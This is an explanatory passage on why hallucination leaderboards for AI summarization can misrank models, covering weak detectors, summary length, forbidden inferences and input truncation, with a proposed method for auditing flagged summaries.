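Weak detectors can distort a ranking further. Of the 45 pairs formed by ten models, Vectara's earlier leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from *FaithBench*'s human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. A random order would reverse about 22 on average. This comparison counts benign and questionable errors as well as clear ones.

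### Why a stronger model can score worse

A small model like Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may score well partly because of how it writes. Tamber and colleagues point out that a system can avoid hallucinations entirely by copying parts of the article. A model that rewords more and connects facts from different paragraphs has more chances to make mistakes, even if it makes fewer per attempt.

Longer summaries have more room for error. A leaderboard that counts summaries with at least one error will therefore rank a model that makes fifteen claims per summary below one that makes five, even if both get the same share of their claims wrong. Vectara reports each model's average summary length, so readers can check for this effect.

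A stronger model may also draw more inferences. Vectara's prompt forbids them, so a model that works out a total from two figures breaks the instructions even if the total is right and most readers would accept it. A detector may also wrongly reject a valid inference or an unusual rewording, as the judge did with the legal answers.

Limits on input length can lower some models' scores. In the test of long legal cases, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.3 on the checklist and the larger Claude Opus 4.1 scored 55.3. Both could read only 200,000 tokens, so the researchers cut the ends off the documents in the longest cases. The software that compared single details, such as dates, also agreed with human judgments at most 74% of the time. The one-point gap is therefore too small to rank the two models.

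The stronger model may also make more real errors. For example, a model that reasons at length before it writes could bring in more background knowledge. Vectara's overall rates can't separate this from the other explanations. To find out, people could take 100 flagged summaries from Gemini 3 Pro and 100 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and sort the flagged statements into real errors, valid inferences and false alarms. They would also need to check some summaries that the detector accepted, in case it misses more errors from one model than from the other.
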